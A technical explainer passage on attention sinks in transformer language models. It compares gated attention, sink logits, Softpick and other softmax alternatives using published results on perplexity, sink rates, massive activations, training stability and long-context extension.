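An explicit sink reduces unwanted output but doesn't help a head find the right token among many others. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, where they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to search a collection of documents in its context. The model found the right document 95.8% of the time when the collection had about 45,000 tokens, but only 0.2% of the time when it had about a million. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the overall size of the output barely changed.

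Making the sink's strength depend on the length of the text barely helped. The gate identity implies that a sink multiplies the contributions of all tokens by the same factor, so a document that supplies 1% of the head's output before the gate still supplies 1% after it.

Multiplying the logits by the logarithm of the number of documents worked much better, because it widens the gaps between the logits. If the right token's logit is 5 higher than each of 10,000 others, that token gets about 1.5% of the weight. Doubling every logit raises the gap to 10 and the token's share to 69%, whereas a sink would leave the ratio between the right token's weight and the others' unchanged. This kind of scaling, combined with a method that limits how many documents the model attends to in its middle layers, raised accuracy on the million-token collection from 0.2% to 20.0%.

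## Removing the sink with gates or a different normalisation

Gated attention leaves softmax unchanged and multiplies a head's output by a number that the model computes from the token it is updating. Unlike a sink logit, the gate can reduce a head's output to almost nothing whatever the head's token logits are. Designers can also replace softmax with a function whose weights don't have to sum to one.

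### Where to put a gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared over 30 variants of the formula

gated Y = Y ⊙ sigmoid(x W)

where Y is the vector to be gated, x is the token's normalised residual vector and W is a learned matrix. If the input to the sigmoid is −4.6, the gate is 0.01 and the output shrinks a hundredfold, however long the text is. An ordinary sink, by contrast, needs a higher logit as the text grows.

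A gate can act on the queries, the keys, the values, each head's output, or the attention block's output after the last matrix has combined the heads. It can have one number per head or one for every entry of the vector. Qiu and colleagues tested these options in models trained on 400 billion tokens, with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for each token. They also made the model larger in other ways to check whether a gate helps only because it adds parameters.

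| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 48 query heads per layer instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Wider choice of feed-forward experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate on head output, per entry | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| Gate on head output, per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on values, per entry | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
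| Gate on keys, per entry | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Gate on queries, per entry | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| Gate on block output, per entry | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |

A gate on the head output works best. A version with one gate value per head adds about 0.01% to the model's parameters and still achieves nearly nine-tenths of the improvement in perplexity. Gates on queries and keys do little, probably because they change only the logits, so the attention weights still sum to one. A gate on the block output can't switch off a single head because it acts after the heads have been combined.

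Qiu and colleagues explain the weak result for the block output differently. The value and output matrices together form one linear map that passes through a vector of only 128 entries. A nonlinear function between the two matrices lets the model compute things this linear map cannot, and a gate after both doesn't provide that. To test this, they applied RMSNorm, which is nonlinear, to each head's output. This lowered perplexity to 5.847 with almost no added parameters. RMSNorm removes differences in the size of a head's output, so it should make idling harder. Some of the benefit of gating is therefore probably unrelated to sinks.

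### What happens to the sink and to massive activations

The next table covers the same 15-billion-parameter models. The gate value is averaged over the test text, and the largest activation is each layer's maximum, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head output, per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
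| Head output, per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head output, same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values, per entry | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head output, learned constant | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Head output, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The two gates that nearly eliminate the sink are closed most of the time. The gate limited to the range from 0.5 to 1 cannot switch a head off, and the model with that gate keeps almost all of its sink. This model still gets nearly half of the improvement in perplexity, which is further evidence that gates help in more than one way.

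The gate on values reduces the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, almost as far as the best gates do, but the first token still receives 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks don't require massive activations, which agrees with the normalisation experiments by Shangwen Sun and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues also write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, but in their own results it falls by more than a third.

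The remaining sink probably occurs because a value gate depends on the token that receives attention. The gate can shorten the value vectors of uninformative tokens, but only for all queries at once. A head that uses a token for one query but not for another still has to move its attention weight elsewhere for the second query.

### Which information the gate needs

Sun and colleagues varied the information available to the gate in their seven-billion-parameter model. "Per channel" means a separate gate for each entry.

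| Gate depends on | Number of gates | Perplexity | Sink rate | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Current representation | per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current representation | per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current representation | one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (learned constant) | per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
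| Nothing (learned constant) | one for all heads | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Original token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The sink nearly disappears only when each head has its own gate that depends on the token's vector at that layer. Constant gates and gates based on position leave the sink rate above 40%. A gate based on the word alone lowers it to 31.1%, which is consistent with some heads' usefulness depending partly on the current word, as with the Gemma head that responds to apostrophes.

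Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is an implicit gate, which a model builds when it has no explicit one. The mathematics supports this. As the previous section explained, a sink with a value near zero multiplies the rest of the head's output by sigmoid(L − z₁), where L is the logsumexp of the other logits and z₁ is the sink's logit. The sink's key k is nearly constant, so leaving aside rotary embeddings,

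z₁ = (x W_q) · k / √d = x · u

where W_q is the query matrix and u is a vector that depends almost entirely on the model's weights. The two kinds of gate are then

- sink: sigmoid(L − x · u)
- explicit gate, one per head: sigmoid(x · w)

The sink and a per-head gate computed from x both compare x with one learned direction per head. A constant gate does not depend on x, and a single gate shared by all heads has only one direction, so neither can fully replace the sink.

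The head outputs also support this reading. In Qiu and colleagues' gated model, their average magnitude was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. The ungated model, which had sinks, produced outputs about as small as those after the gate. The constant gates weaken an objection to the no-op argument, that a gate might remove sinks merely by changing the gradients during training. A constant gate also changes the gradients, but the sinks remain.

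Removing the sink had almost no effect on perplexity in the seven-billion-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues report larger gains, but the gains were smallest in their fairest comparison, in which they narrowed the feed-forward blocks to offset the parameters added by the gate. In that comparison, a 28-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters had 1.3% lower perplexity with the gate than without it after 400 billion training tokens, and 0.8% lower after 3.5 trillion.

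Gates also help in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *LT2* (2026) found that attention to the first token grew with each loop, because every pass started from a residual stream that already contained the sink. One gate per head suppressed this growth and slightly improved every variant with softmax attention.

### Tolerance of high learning rates

A higher learning rate can speed up training but also make it unstable. Qiu and colleagues tested this with 48-layer models of 1.7 billion parameters, again keeping the total parameter count equal. The gated models in the table have one gate per entry of the head output.

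| Training tokens | Peak learning rate | Perplexity without gate | Perplexity with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 400 billion | 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 1 trillion | 0.008 | diverged | 7.078 |

The gated models remain stable at a learning rate that destabilises the others. The higher rate barely changes the gated models' perplexity but improves their benchmark scores more. In the runs on 400 billion tokens, doubling the learning rate raised the gated model's MMLU score from 52.44 to 54.47.

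Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit training. This is probably not the full explanation, because training at a learning rate of 0.008 still failed to converge properly when they clipped the output of every block at 300 or at 100 before adding it to the residual stream.

Removing the sink isn't necessary for stability. Sandwich normalisation without a gate reduced perplexity from 9.195 to 7.407 at a learning rate of 0.008, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments, that kind of normalisation left the sink rate almost unchanged. A gate and sandwich normalisation both limit how much a block can add to the residual stream, but clipping failed, so a hard limit alone is not enough.

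### Extending the context

Qiu and colleagues also extended the context length of the models they had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. They first trained the models on another 80 billion tokens, in texts of 32,000 tokens, and then used YaRN, a method that adjusts rotary embeddings for longer texts, to reach 128,000 tokens. The table shows scores on RULER, a set of long-context tests.

| Text length | No gate, before YaRN | Gate, before YaRN | No gate, after YaRN | Gate, after YaRN |
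|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before YaRN, the gate makes little difference, and at 32,000 tokens the gated and ungated models score almost the same. An attention sink therefore doesn't seem to harm a model's use of long texts within its training length. The large gap appears only after YaRN, which more than halves the ungated model's score at 32,000 tokens.

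Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on a precise balance between the sink's logit and the others, which YaRN upsets by changing the logits. An explicit gate doesn't use rotary embeddings, so YaRN cannot disturb it directly. They present this as a hypothesis without a theoretical account, and a simple test would be to measure the sink's share of attention before and after YaRN. Their result shows that gated models tolerate YaRN better, not that they handle long contexts better in general.

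### Replacing softmax

Unnormalised sigmoid attention almost eliminated sinks in Gu and colleagues' models, but an idle head still has to keep every logit low. With 1,000 tokens, each logit must be about −11.5 for the weights to add up to 0.01.

ReLU attention, which can solve Ran-Milo's trigger task without a sink, gives a token zero weight whenever its logit is negative. But a weight stuck at zero has no gradient, so training cannot easily make it positive again.

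Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, tried to combine exact zeros with the good training behaviour of softmax. Their function is

softpick(z)ⱼ = max(exp(zⱼ) − 1, 0) / (|exp(z₁) − 1| + … + |exp(zₙ) − 1|)

Subtracting 1 from the exponential gives a negative value for each negative logit. The numerator replaces these values with zero, but the denominator includes their absolute values, so the weights can sum to less than one. For logits of 2, −1 and −3, the terms in the denominator are 6.39, 0.63 and 0.95, so the first token gets a weight of 0.80 and the others get zero. If all the logits are negative, every weight is zero and the head adds nothing.

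Counting negative logits in the denominator helps remove the sink. Zuhri and colleagues also trained a version of softmax that ignores negative logits, so its weights sum to one whenever any logit is positive. In short training runs, its sink rate was still 25.60%, compared with 34.89% for ordinary softmax.

### Softpick at two sizes

Zuhri and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens and models with 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion.

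| Measure | 340M, softmax | 340M, Softpick | 1.8B, softmax | 1.8B, Softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink rate | 63.41% | 0.00% | 14.96% | 0.00% |
| WikiText perplexity (per word) | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |
| ARC-Easy | 60.35% | 61.11% | 72.73% | 68.60% |
| LAMBADA | 36.25% | 36.21% | 49.43% | 43.51% |
| SciQ | 83.20% | 83.60% | 90.10% | 87.00% |

At the smaller size, Softpick removes the sink and reduces the largest activation from 240 to 45, while its training loss differs from softmax's by only 0.004. At the larger size, its loss is 0.12 higher than softmax's, which corresponds to about 13% higher perplexity, and it scores worse on every benchmark.

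Softpick's advantage under quantisation also fades in the larger model. With 3-bit weights from GPTQ, a common quantisation method, the smaller Softpick model had a perplexity of 31.53, compared with 34.57 for softmax. At 1.8 billion parameters the order reversed, with 21.77 for Softpick and 19.24 for softmax. The larger Softpick model was ahead only at 2 bits, where its perplexity of 336, compared with 4,660 for softmax, was still too high to be useful.

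One possible cause is what Zuhri and colleagues call underscoring. Each token with a negative logit can add as much as 1 to the denominator, so many irrelevant tokens can shrink the weight of a relevant one.

| Logit of the 1,000 others | Weight of the relevant token, softmax | Weight of the relevant token, Softpick |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.523 | 0.146 |
| −5 | 0.957 | 0.129 |

As the other tokens become less relevant, the relevant token gains weight under softmax but loses a little under Softpick. Softpick gives the other tokens no weight, so the head attends to the right token but its output is weak.

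The second possible cause is dead heads, which output almost nothing for at least 95% of tokens. At the end of training, 9.11% of heads were dead in the smaller model and 20.90% in the larger one. Some of these heads are specialised and still useful. Removing the dead heads from the smaller model raised its perplexity from 26.47 to 65.42. In the larger model, perplexity rose only from 20.94 to 21.47, so most of its dead heads seem to be wasted.

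### The failure at initialisation

An obvious remedy for underscoring, leaving the negative logits out of the denominator, fails in training. *Underscoring the Problem* (Sood, Singh and Bansal, 2026) shows why. Despite the paper's subtitle, "Why Softpick Fails at Initialization", Softpick itself trained normally in these experiments. The versions that removed or reduced the negative part of the denominator failed.

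At the start of training, logits are about equally likely to be positive or negative. If they are independent, a token that can attend to t tokens has only negative logits with probability 1/2ᵗ. Summed over all positions, this gives about one such token per head per sequence on average, usually near the beginning. For these tokens, the positive part of the denominator is zero, and so are the output and its gradient.

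The problem arises in cases close to this one, such as when a single logit has a barely positive value η. Without the negative part, its weight is about η / (η + ε), where ε is a constant of 0.000001 that prevents division by zero. Raising η from zero to one millionth therefore raises the weight from 0 to 0.5. These steep changes produced gradients of 10¹² and more, and the loss of a 130-million-parameter model stayed at 10.39, the level of random guessing. In Softpick, the negative part keeps the denominator well above zero.

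Sood and colleagues found one modification that trains from scratch. It keeps the full denominator when computing the output but ignores the negative part when computing gradients. At 230 million parameters, a model with this change recalled a passkey from about 1,024 tokens of text every time, while a Softpick model never did. But at 130 million parameters, the Softpick model recalled it 99.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the modified model.

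Sood and colleagues consider this reversal consistent with underscoring, but they trained only one model of each kind at each size. The 340-million-parameter Softpick model released by Zuhri and colleagues recalled 96.7% of passkeys at the same length, so the failure at 230 million parameters may be due to chance in a single run. The diagnosis explains why a simple repair of Softpick doesn't work, but not why Softpick falls behind softmax at 1.8 billion parameters.

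### Comparing the methods in the same model

Zuhri and colleagues also compared several methods in their 340-million-parameter design. They stopped these runs after 10,000 steps, a tenth of the full training and too few for useful benchmark scores.

| Method | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 271 |
| Softmax-off-by-one | 16.36% | 84 |
| Sink logits | 8.78% | 107 |
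| Gated attention | 2.00% | 49 |
| Softpick | 0.00% | 59 |

The order fits the gate account. Softmax-off-by-one has a fixed threshold, a sink logit has a learned one, and an explicit gate can respond directly to the current token. Softpick's figure is less comparable because its weights often sum to much less than one, so they rarely exceed the fixed cutoff of 0.3.

### A pilot in which the gate stayed open

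*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports an apparent exception from September 2026. Its models had eight layers and about one million parameters, and trained for 1,500 steps on artificial sequences of 96 tokens, with three runs per design. Adding a gate per entry cut the largest hidden value from 74.9 to 36.2, but the first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. That share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across the three ungated runs, so the paper calls the comparison of sinks inconclusive.

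The gate values suggest that the sink remained because the pilot's heads had not learned to be idle by closing their gates. The gates averaged 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model. When Qiu and colleagues prevented the gate from closing below 0.5, it averaged a similar 0.653 and the sink also remained.

The seven-billion-parameter models of Sun and colleagues trained on over 40,000 times as many tokens as the pilot, which gave their gates far more time to close. But gates don't need that much training, since the 340-million-parameter gated model in the table above had lost nearly all its sinks after about five billion tokens. The pilot's small size and artificial task may also have mattered, and no experiment has separated these causes.

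The largest hidden value fell, much as it did with Qiu and colleagues' value gate, but even in the ungated pilot models it averaged only 74.9, which is too low to count as a massive activation.

The pilot also tested a simplified version of Kimi K3's design, with three linear attention layers for every gated softmax layer. In one variant, each layer received a weighted average of earlier blocks' outputs instead of their running sum. This cut the largest value from 97.9 to 38.9 without reducing the sink. An average cannot exceed the largest of its inputs, so part of this drop comes from the averaging itself. Neither variant learned the retrieval task, so their attention patterns are a poor guide to Kimi K3.

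### Which open-weight models use gates

Alibaba's Qwen team, which led the work on gated attention, uses it in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has gates in all 24 of its softmax layers and uses linear attention in the other 69. GPT-OSS, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 use sink logits instead. All these models keep softmax in at least some layers, so developers have so far preferred to add something to softmax rather than replace it.

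### Costs and conversion

| Method | Added parameters | Fast attention software |
|---|---|---|
| Gate per head | 1.6 million in a 15-billion-parameter model | works unchanged |
| Gate per entry | 201 million in the same model | works unchanged |
| Sink logit | one per head | must include the sink or return the logsumexp |
| Unnormalised sigmoid | none | needs its own version |
| Softpick | none | needs its own version |

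A gate acts after the attention weights are computed. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses one gate per head, notes that the causal mask and softmax normalisation stay the same. Qiu and colleagues measured less than 2% extra running time from gating. Softpick adds no parameters, but Zuhri and colleagues had to derive new forward and backward calculations for FlashAttention-2. Softpick's attention maps are almost entirely zeros (99.34% in the smaller model), which could in principle save computation, but only with software that skips them.

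Converting a finished model is harder than these overheads suggest. An engineer can add a gate without changing the model's output by starting the gate at 1, but the sink then remains until the heads learn to close their gates through further training. Bondarenko and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that gates added to a pretrained model can reduce outliers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists adapting finished models with little compute among the open problems.

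Replacing softmax in a trained model is a larger change than adding a gate. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so useful logits need not be positive. In Llama 2 7B, many logits between ordinary tokens are negative, and Softpick would set all of those weights to zero. The model would then need to relearn much of its attention, whereas a model with a new gate can start from its existing behaviour.
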